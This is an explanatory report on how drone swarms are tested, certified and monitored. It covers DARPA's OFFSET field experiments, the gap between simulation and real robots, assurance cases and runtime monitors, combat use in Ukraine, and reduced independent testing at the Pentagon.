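If developers change the software, the swarm should repeat the earlier steps, though these are easy to skip in the field. During the last exercise of OFFSET, DARPA's swarm programme, Northrop Grumman's team changed where its drones landed when their batteries ran low. Taranta and colleagues report that the team wrote the change and checked it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than 70 drones. The earlier landings were then evidence about an older version of the software.

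### Mixing real and virtual vehicles

Northrop Grumman's team built two kinds of simulation. The detailed one ran the same software as the real vehicles, but a single computer could simulate only about ten vehicles this way. The simpler one imitated the vehicles' responses and could run more than 100. Even the detailed version had no active physics and represented each vehicle's body as a box, so it could reveal a fault in the navigation software but not how a gust would affect a drone.

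Both of OFFSET's main teams could also mix real and virtual vehicles in the same mission. This saves a lot of transport and repair, and it allows tests that would otherwise be too dangerous, such as sending a virtual drone straight at a real one to see whether the real one turns away.

A trial that mixes real and virtual vehicles can test crowding across the whole swarm only if the two kinds affect each other. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, noted that the virtual drones used by the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN neither got in the way of real drones nor had to avoid them. A mission with 20 real drones and 80 virtual ones would therefore test an operator's ability to command 100 drones, but it would test crowding among only the 20 real ones. Virtual vehicles also have no radios, so they don't compete for airtime as real ones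 do. Testers should say which effects the virtual vehicles reproduce instead of just reporting a "100-vehicle test".

### Why good controllers can do worse on real robots

The difference between simulation and reality, known as the reality gap, usually lowers a controller's performance when it moves from simulated robots to real ones. The drop can vary between controllers, so the best one in simulation may not be the best in the field. For example, neural networks that researchers evolved in simulation to control robot swarms did well there but poorly on real robots, and the researchers could no longer rank the methods that had produced them.

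One explanation for the drop in performance between simulation and field trials is that the design process takes advantage of quirks in the simulator. Suppose controller A searches 95% of an area in the simulator used to design it, and controller B searches 88%. If A depends on every vehicle turning by exactly the right angle, wind might reduce its coverage to 70% and B's only to 85%. Performance can also drop when engineers move a controller to a second simulator that is no more complex than the first, so the drop can occur even if reality is no more complex than the simulator.

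A second simulator can warn testers that a controller may perform worse on real robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, compared several ways of predicting how controllers would perform in reality. They used 1,021 controllers that researchers had already run on physical robots in seven earlier studies. Testing a controller on a different simulation model predicted its real performance better than testing it on the model used to design it. The second model is an independent check only if the designers don't have access to it. If they keep adjusting a controller until it passes on both models, the second becomes part of the design process and testers need a third.

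More detailed simulators help, but probably not enough. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* argues that a simulation can never exactly match the real system, and that simulating thousands of robots in detail would take more computing power than anyone can reasonably provide. The argument about computing power is weaker for a swarm of 50. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, points out that field tests still reveal faults that extensive simulation missed.

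*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) shows that the gap between simulation and real robots can vary with the task. Researchers trained swarms to imitate demonstrated behaviours and then tested the controllers on real robots, where most of the behaviours were still easy to recognise. But the real robots had a protection layer that made them slow down, turn away or stop before they collided, while in simulation some collisions were an acceptable part of the behaviour. The layer interfered when the robots had to gather or drive at full speed. It seems to have helped when they had to drive at a controlled speed, which they did better than in simulation. It made little difference when they stood still or spread out, because they rarely met.

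One controller that should have made the robots spread out instead produced something like gathering. In a search swarm, that would leave most of the area unsearched.

The protection layer shows why the order in which engineers add safety software matters. If they add collision avoidance only when the vehicles are ready to fly, the earlier simulations won't represent the swarm used in the field trials.

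### Why ten vehicles can't show what 100 will do

Suppose each pair of vehicles has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a near miss during a mission. Ten vehicles make 45 pairs, so a near miss happens on about 0.45% of missions. A hundred vehicles make 4,950 pairs, and the chance of at least one near miss is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{4950}\approx 0.39$$

or about 39%. A team could fly ten vehicles 100 times and still have a 64% chance of never seeing a near miss, even though the rules and the vehicles are the same.

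This assumes that the pairs are independent and that both swarms fly in areas of the same size. If the area for the larger swarm were ten times as large, each pair would meet about a tenth as often, and the figure for 100 vehicles would fall to about 5%. Testers who increase the size of a swarm should therefore state whether they kept the area or the density the same.

Radio networks can fail more suddenly. Northrop Grumman's team began with ordinary Wi-Fi, but the concrete buildings at the training sites created large dead zones. The team switched to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay one another's messages, but the standard messaging software couldn't handle more than a few tens of vehicles. So many radios transmitted at once that messages were lost, and resending them added traffic that made the network practically unusable. The supplier's engineers couldn't solve the problem for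 hundreds of vehicles, so the team wrote its own messaging system.

A ten-vehicle trial would probably not have revealed this problem. Among recent outdoor trials with published measurements, the 2025 flocking flights used ten drones and the 2026 test of collision boxes used eight, so their results can't rule out a similar problem in a larger swarm.

The effect of adding vehicles also depends on the task. *Data for Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms* describes three general patterns: as a swarm grows, performance can keep rising, level off, or rise and then fall. All three can look the same between five and ten vehicles. The sequence above therefore includes groups of 20 and 35, with a forecast before each increase. If testers expect 35 vehicles to search 70% of the area but the vehicles search only 55%, they may already be getting in one another's way, and adding 15 more could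 worsen performance.

### What happened in OFFSET's field experiments

OFFSET is a useful test of these ideas because its teams kept enlarging their swarms and published much of what went wrong. The programme began in 2017 and held six field experiments, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The first was indoors in New York in March 2018, and the other five were at military training sites with mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* reports that the Raytheon BBN team's missions involved up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground robots in December 2019, and up to 50 aircraft and 60 ground robots in 2020. The team had 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots for the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

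Piedfort (2021), in *NIWC Pacific's swarming experimentation aims to advance autonomous warfare*, described the plan for that exercise as a six-hour mission over eight square blocks with 250 vehicles. The actual missions lasted up to three and a half hours, and neither team used 250 vehicles. Taranta and colleagues attribute the shortfall in vehicles to logistics, not technology. But a swarm isn't ready to deploy if its crew can't transport, charge and repair it in time.

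The number of vehicles in a trial also depends on when testers count them. The Raytheon BBN team wanted 250 vehicles but owned 183. The 74 real vehicles that set out on 16 November were 81% of those in the launch area but 30% of the original target. Fifteen minutes into the mission, most of the launched drones had returned because they had finished their tasks, run low on power or met simulated enemies that disabled them. Testers should therefore report how many vehicles are present, how many launch, and how many are doing useful work in each minute.

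Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 vehicles to support its 174-vehicle demonstration. Its ground robots couldn't locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the first of the mission's four phases, deploying the swarm and gathering information. It did this quite well. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 objects in roughly the first 20 minutes. The site had 1,901 printed markers representing people, hazards and other things, although some objects may have carried several markers.

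Communication was a problem for both teams. Raytheon BBN's vehicles used a mobile phone network and needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so buildings and trees regularly cut them off. Taranta and colleagues point out that two neighbouring drones on such a network can't communicate unless both are connected to the base station, which makes collisions more likely. Northrop Grumman's mesh network avoided this, but nobody could command the swarm if the program that turned the operator's orders into tasks failed.

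The hardware needed constant attention. Vehicles of the same model behaved differently from one another, and the flight controllers had to be calibrated and updated individually. Most drones could fly only 10 to 20 minutes. To keep 81 drones in the air with 20-minute batteries, a crew would have to change about four batteries a minute. Northrop Grumman's team had eight or nine field staff in addition to its four main roles, and about an hour to prepare each mission. The Raytheon BBN team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week.

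At the 2020 exercise, the teams also used data from each run to devise new strategies for the next (DARPA, 2020). This is sensible during development, but it means the 20 shifts the Raytheon BBN team completed at Fort Campbell don't count as 20 trials of the same system.

### Comparing a real launch with simulated ones

The launch area planned for the final exercise at Fort Campbell was too small for 240 vehicles under the Raytheon BBN team's spacing rule, which caused trouble before the exercise began. The drones' GPS positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the rule was to place vehicles 5 metres apart. A square grid of 240 vehicles at that distance covers more than 5,000 square metres, but the planned area was 520 square metres.

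Brown and Adams simulated 800 launches of 60 drones there to see how closely the team could pack them. They recorded a "block" whenever a drone couldn't find a clear path. The total time that drones spent blocked was a better measure than the number of blocks, and it fell as the spacing increased, with little benefit beyond 4 metres. Counting blocks alone would have favoured the worst spacing, 2 metres, where blocks were fewest but lasted much longer. Drones got stuck in the launch area and never reached the places where they might have been blocked again. Launching in two or three waves also helped, while too many waves could make congestion worse.

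After the exercise, Brown and Adams ran the mission plan from 16 November 20 times in simulation and compared the results with the first hour of the real mission. At the start, the real swarm had 31 new blocks, while the simulated swarm averaged 38, with a standard deviation of about 9. The correlation between the real and simulated numbers of new blocks per minute was 0.82, so the simulation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the real figures.

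The correlation of 0.996 for how long blocks lasted is less impressive than it looks. It seems to compare how many blocks fell into each range of durations, and in both cases most lasted less than 30 seconds, so any simulator that produced mostly short blocks would score close to 1.

The simulation was less accurate away from the launch area. It produced many blocks around one heavily defended building, but the real mission had none there because simulated enemies disabled the drones before they could crowd together. The simulator didn't include these enemies or the commander's extra orders. Brown and Adams conclude that the simulator is useful for planning how to reduce congestion, which seems fair. They also say that understanding the outcome of a whole mission would require simulating the enemies too.

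### Safety and records on the range

The 5-metre rule was one of several precautions at Fort Campbell. Raytheon BBN's drones climbed to random heights between 25 and 50 metres before crossing the town, and returned automatically when their batteries ran low. Safety spotters watched from around the site, and visitors stayed in designated areas. Since people can follow only a few moving objects at once, it makes sense to assign each spotter an area to watch instead of specific vehicles.

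Northrop Grumman's operator could also use a separate emergency channel to make every drone land and switch off its motors. This channel shared the 2.4 GHz range with the swarm's ordinary radios, so testers should check that interference can't block both.

The example acceptance criteria require tracking from outside the swarm, but in the data that Brown and Adams analysed, the vehicles reported their own GPS positions and marked themselves as blocked. If each position may be wrong by 5 metres, two drones that appear 10 metres apart could be touching. Testers can use these records to see where traffic built up, but they would need ground cameras, radar or more precise satellite receivers to establish whether drones stayed 5 metres apart.

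Clock errors cause similar mistakes. If two drones approach each other at 20 metres per second and their clocks differ by half a second, the calculated distance between them could be wrong by 10 metres. Testers should synchronise every clock before a flight and check them afterwards, because clocks can drift during a mission of several hours.

The US Navy's information warfare centre, NIWC Pacific, built much of OFFSET's measuring equipment. Piedfort describes more than 100 electronic sensors with Bluetooth beacons that could interact with the vehicles. Software collected measurements such as the area covered and the number of targets found, then produced reports automatically. The installation at Fort Campbell used over 8,000 metres of network cable. The equipment was good at measuring progress through the mission, but a swarm can find many targets and still behave unsafely, for example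 if its vehicles nearly collide.

Missing records can waste an expensive trial. Brown and Adams analysed only one shift from the final exercise in detail. On 17 November, wind gusts of up to 29 miles per hour disrupted operations. In the later shifts, both teams flew together and shared their position data, which made it hard to tell from the logs which team owned each vehicle. DARPA announced the joint flights only during the exercise, so nobody had adjusted the logs for them. Even on the shift they analysed, nobody recorded exactly when crews changed the second round of batteries. Each record should therefore include the vehicle's owner and software version, and someone should log every manual task.

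Field trial records should include the operator's actions. On 16 November, the commander relieved congestion by nudging blocked drones up or down and cancelling some of their tasks. If testers had recorded only the drones' paths, they might have credited the software with relieving the congestion. An evaluator sat beside the commander with a screen that mirrored the virtual reality display and showed which part the commander could see. Recording a view like this, along with every order and radio conversation, would let testers work out whether an operator missed a problem because it wasn't visible, because they didn't notice it, or because they were busy with something else.

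### New guidelines and recent trials

Militaries are still working out how to test swarms. *TPS, NATO partner to guide human-drone swarm interaction* (Kohler) describes a NATO research group, led by the United States and Sweden, that is drafting guidelines for the command, control, design and operation of swarms. Major Richard Agbeyibor of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, who attended the group's April meeting in Prague, expects operators to set an objective and let the AI manage the details. This makes testing harder because the swarm may respond differently to the same order.

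The school tests the operator and the swarm as a single unit, with repeated rounds of modelling and simulation. This is the right way to find out whether they can do the job together, but it can hide a weakness in either. A skilled operator might rescue a poor swarm in every trial, as the commander at Fort Campbell rescued blocked drones, but a less experienced one might not. Testers should therefore use operators with ordinary training and count how often they have to step in.

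Live trials are also becoming more complicated. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. The Army is using the demonstration to evaluate options for future formations. A demonstration can show that such a combination worked once, but to judge whether it would work again, a tester would need to know how many vehicles launched, how many failed, and how the operators responded to the failures.

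## Deciding on deployment and monitoring the swarm afterwards

After the field trials, an official has to decide whether the swarm may fly real missions and within what limits. Testers can organise their results as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The Department of Defense recommends starting with one broad claim and dividing it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The case should also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false.

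### A short assurance case for the search swarm

Suppose the developer wants approval for one operator to search 12 square kilometres of hills with 50 vehicles for 40 minutes. All the results below are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Gap | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator notices splits in time | Operators noticed 93% of splits within 30 seconds with 25 vehicles and 78% with 50, against a target of 90% | No tests with a second person watching for splits | Group size: 25 vehicles |
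| The vehicles stay together | No accidental splits in 40 live missions with 25 vehicles over 6 square kilometres | No flights with wider spacing | Area: 6 square kilometres |
| Every vehicle can get home | All batteries had at least 20% left after 30 minutes, but some were nearly empty after 40 | No flights in freezing weather | Duration: 30 minutes, above freezing |
| A stop command reaches every vehicle | 299 successes in 299 attempts | No tests with jamming | Conditions: no flights where jamming is likely |
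| The swarm finds people | It found 28 of 30 volunteers on open ground | No tests in forest | Task: searching open ground |

This evidence doesn't support the developer's claim. It might support the narrower claim that a trained operator can safely use 25 vehicles to search 6 square kilometres of open, uninhabited hills for up to 30 minutes.

The restrictions depend on one another. If the official cut the group to 25 but left the area at 12 square kilometres, the vehicles would be further apart than in any of the live missions and might lose contact with their neighbours.

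Even the narrower claim leaves some risk, because forty missions without a split are consistent with a true split rate of up to about 7%. That rate would be far too high beside an airport, but over empty hills a split mostly delays the search, so an official could reasonably accept the risk. The Department of Defense recommends writing down how much risk is tolerable, and what range of behaviour is acceptable, before deployment. Otherwise, officials could easily decide after an accident that the risk had been acceptable.

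The writer of an assurance case usually wants the system approved, so someone else should look for defeaters. The Department of Defense describes a team that examined a drone flown by a neural network after it had passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. For each command, the team considered what could go wrong if it was missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

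### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

Safety standards for robots mostly cover individual machines. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, proposed a way to build an assurance case for a swarm's emergent behaviour, adapting earlier guidance for machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Define the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards.
2. Write safety requirements for the whole group.
3. Decide what data and test environments the evaluation needs.
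4. Design rules for individual robots that should produce the group behaviour.
5. Verify that behaviour against the requirements.
6. Put the rules on real robots and test them again.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. The last stage includes a log of how real use might differ from the tests.

The case study was a swarm that stores and returns coats at public events. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote separate requirements for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case. For example, no more than about 10% of the robots should normally stand still outside the delivery area, but the limit rises to 20% in the worst case. Robots must slow to under 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. Each trained person should monitor 5 to 20 robots, so a swarm of 50 would need at least three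 people.

A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulation of their 4-by-4-metre laboratory. The exception was the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are.

The case study showed that people can write measurable safety requirements for a swarm and connect them to tests, but not that a cloakroom swarm would be safe at an event with 10,000 guests, the upper end of the intended use. Abeywickrama and colleagues say a worked example of the entire process is still to come.

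Some of the numerical requirements also need revising. One allows fewer than one high-speed collision a day in normal operation, which means none. Another allows communication faults in 10% of the robots to increase such collisions by less than 0.1%, but a percentage increase from zero is meaningless. Even if there were normally one collision a day, testers would have to record millions of collisions to distinguish a 0.1% increase from chance. A limit on the total number of collisions would be easier to test.

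A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), takes its requirements from AERoS and checks them with several verification methods, so that the results can corroborate each other. Using several methods is useful because they suit different requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using a probabilistic model to calculate how long robots stand still, but simulations or real robots to test a faulty wheel, because its physics is hard to model.

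### What runtime monitors can and can't see

A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it operates and triggers a safe response when the system crosses a limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with predictable rules and the authority to take over. It can therefore catch some failures that testing missed, even if nobody fully understands the software it wraps.

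Each search vehicle can check its own battery, its distance from the boundary and from nearby vehicles, and the time since its last contact with the operator. It can't determine whether the swarm has split, whether the search will finish in time, or how many other vehicles have a fault. In the cloakroom, a robot can detect that it has stood still for 10 seconds, but only a view of the whole group can show that 20% of the others have too.

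A ground station can provide that view while it receives reports. The vehicles can also pass counts among themselves, but after a split each half may count only its own members. One remedy is to give every vehicle the number that took off. If 50 took off and one half counts 25, it can then calculate that 25 are missing, but not where they are.

The safe response, or fallback, can cause trouble of its own. Suppose a vehicle with a faulty sensor stops and hovers. The vehicles behind it come too close, so their monitors make them stop as well. If each vehicle that stops causes an average of R others to stop, one fault stops about

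$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

vehicles in total, provided that R is less than 1. That is two vehicles if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the whole swarm could stop. Testers can estimate R by making one vehicle stop and counting how many others stop as a direct result, and they should repeat this at several spacings, because R will probably be higher in a tight formation.

False alarms make this more serious. If each monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours of flight, a swarm of 50 vehicles flying 40-minute missions will have about one every three missions. With R at 0.9, each false alarm would stop around ten healthy vehicles.

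A shared cause, such as a gust or a loss of satellite navigation, can also trigger many monitors at once. A fallback of climbing 20 metres works for one vehicle, but if half the vehicles climb, they may reach the height at which the other half are flying. Designers can give the vehicles different heights and short random delays, although a delay doesn't help if the danger is immediate. Testers should trigger the fallback in one vehicle, then in ten, then in all 50, starting in simulation.

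The Department of Defense acknowledges that safety limits are hard to define and that monitors themselves need testing. But its advice on monitors doesn't discuss many vehicles triggering a fallback at once, so a swarm developer could follow it and still miss this problem.

### Certifying one task at a time

The approval in the example covers one task under stated conditions. The Department of Defense calls this task-based certification and compares it to how people earn qualifications step by step. The search swarm might first qualify for open hills in daylight, then for night searches, then for forest. Testers can withhold approval for one task without grounding the swarm.

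This suits swarms well, but two tasks that are safe separately may not be safe together. A swarm might qualify for searching and for relaying radio messages, then split up when half the vehicles search and half relay. Testers therefore need to check the change from one task to another and any combination of tasks that the swarm will do at the same time.

A certificate also has to say which changes would make it invalid. The following rules would be a reasonable start for the search swarm.

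| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing or flocking rules | The group may behave differently even if only one number changed | Simulation searches, proofs that used the old rules, and live groups of increasing size |
| Display or alerts | The operator may notice problems later | Freeze tests and response times |
| Task or terrain | Sensors, routes and possible harms all change | Mission trials, and the hazard analysis |
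| More vehicles | More crowding, radio traffic and workload | Operator tests, stop commands and live flights at the new size |
| Fewer vehicles in the same area | Vehicles may lose touch with their neighbours | Tests for splits and gaps in the search |
| Another organisation's drones nearby | The two sets of avoidance rules may conflict | Joint simulations, then a joint flight |

Repeating every test after every update would make updates very slow. The Department of Defense suggests separating safety-critical software from the rest, so that developers can change the rest with only limited testing. This is sensible for a single vehicle, but vehicles in a swarm share a radio network and airspace, however their software is divided. For example, an update that sends sharper camera pictures wouldn't change the flight controls, but the extra radio traffic could delay a stop command. Before relying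 on limited testing, someone should check whether an update affects radio traffic, timing or where the vehicles fly.

Missions after approval provide more evidence. Suppose the official approved the swarm on the understanding that it would leave its area on no more than 1% of missions, and it then leaves on three of the first 50. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of three or more such missions would be about 1.4%, so the official should suspend the approval until somebody finds the cause.

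Apparent improvements need the same care. If the swarm splits four times in its first 100 missions and once in the next 100, the drop may be due to chance. Even if nothing had changed, at least four of the five splits would fall in the first 100 missions about 19% of the time. The missions may also have become easier, which the Department of Defense notes most models of improvement over time don't take into account.

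### What combat use shows

Swarms are already used in combat, and supporters can cite this as evidence that they work. The clearest example is software from the company Swarmer, which Ukrainian forces use to coordinate small groups of armed drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes an operator who sets a target zone, orders strikes based on video from a reconnaissance drone, and can abort the mission. The drones decide among themselves which acts first and when.

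A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's technology more than 100 times. The software is designed to handle up to 690 drones, but its largest successful test had 25, and the company was preparing for a test with 100. A typical combat mission used three drones and a crew of three. These figures come from people with different kinds of knowledge and include no independent measurements of how often the drones obeyed, so they can't support a claim that one person controls a large swarm in combat.

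The operator could also transmit to the drones only once a minute, to make enemy interference harder. In the earlier example, stray vehicles reach an aircraft approach path in 120 seconds and a typical correction takes 45. If the operator had just missed a chance to transmit, the minute's wait would raise that to 105 seconds. The delay may be worth accepting in a war zone, but it can make a system designed for combat less suitable elsewhere.

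Reports of fully autonomous strikes are much less certain. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an August commentary in Small Wars Journal, discusses a claim that became public on 10 June. Its source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without a human deciding to attack. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim and officially says it does not field such systems.

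If the claim is true, nobody had active control of those drones after the link was cut. Small Wars Journal points out that such drones may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to find out whether an attack was lawful. Without those records, a tester also couldn't learn much from the event, even if the drones did everything their developers wanted.

Operational success is also weak evidence of control because a mission can succeed without the operator ever needing to intervene. Suppose a unit flies 100 successful missions and the operator tries to abort five of them, succeeding each time. That result is consistent with an abort command that fails up to 45% of the time. The other 95 missions don't test the command. Units also have reasons to publicise successes and keep failures secret. Results with three drones can't show how 50 would crowd together or split.

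Combat reveals jamming, improvised tactics and tired operators in ways a test range may not. Testers could make much better use of it if units recorded every order and mission, including orders that failed and missions that went badly.

### Fast fielding and independent testing

Those who want faster fielding argue that slow testing also leads to deaths. If the search swarm would save one extra person every two months, six more months of testing would mean about three more deaths. In war, an opponent may have changed tactics by the time a test report is ready. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert note in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon's Replicator programme awarded some contracts for drone prototypes within 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in November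 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

Accepting risk in swarm development only works if the risk stays in acquisition. A swarm that splits on a test range delays the developer, but a split during a mission can harm the operator and anyone underneath. Schmidt and colleagues warn that one faulty update could affect many connected systems, and cite a Defense Science Board study that found the gap between fielding and testing was widening. Developers also have reasons to choose favourable test conditions, and often do so without noticing. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983 after problems with the M16 rifle in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

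The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Schmidt and colleagues support rapid updates and want evidence from developmental tests to count towards operational ones, so that testers don't repeat work. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that testers help plan programmes from the start and test in repeated rounds. The department fully agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one.

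Restricted approval can also reduce the conflict. The 25-vehicle swarm could start searching empty hills now while testing of the 50-vehicle version continues. But this requires staff outside the programme who can refuse the larger version if the tests go badly.

### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to it. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of rapid deployment. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

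The office lost about three-quarters of its authorised civilian posts at first, but only about half of its people. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts fell to 30 in June 2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that there were 126 before the cuts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times (2025) reported 94 people working there, including military staff, and a new limit of 46.

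The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's yearly figures show it is the number afterwards.) Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, each authorised civilian post had about 3.8 programmes in early 2026, up from about 2.1 before the cuts.

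GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they were covering more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and a halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and is particularly important for a swarm that depends on radio. Defense News notes that GAO identified a greater risk of undetected problems, not a confirmed case of one reaching troops.

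Fast-track programmes are the largest gap in oversight. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for fielding equipment quickly. These programmes fall outside its formal mandate, and its staff worried that the armed forces could use the route to avoid operational testing. A swarm fielded this way might never undergo independent testing.

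Outsiders can now check less for themselves. The office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter of complaint from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also wrote that the department had not yet carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations from December.

### Who will test swarms for the Autonomous Warfare Command?

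On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the US military's scattered drone efforts. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment quickly. This could help testers, because problems from the field would reach developers sooner. It could also mean the same organisation buys a swarm, uses it and judges whether it works.

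Nobody has publicly said who will oversee testing for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets out a mission and a timetable but doesn't name anyone for that role. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Owen West, who is on leave from running the unit behind the orchestrator challenge, leads its planning team, which reports directly to Hegseth.

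DOT&E still has legal duties for major weapons programmes, so it would presumably oversee any that the command takes over. Cheaper swarms on the fast-track route might not get the same scrutiny. Under the memo, officials have until 31 December 2026 to consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment, and Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no new law is passed. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether fast-track programmes need explicit oversight by DOT&E. If Congress decides that they do, DOT&E will also need enough people who understand jamming, software updates and group behaviour.
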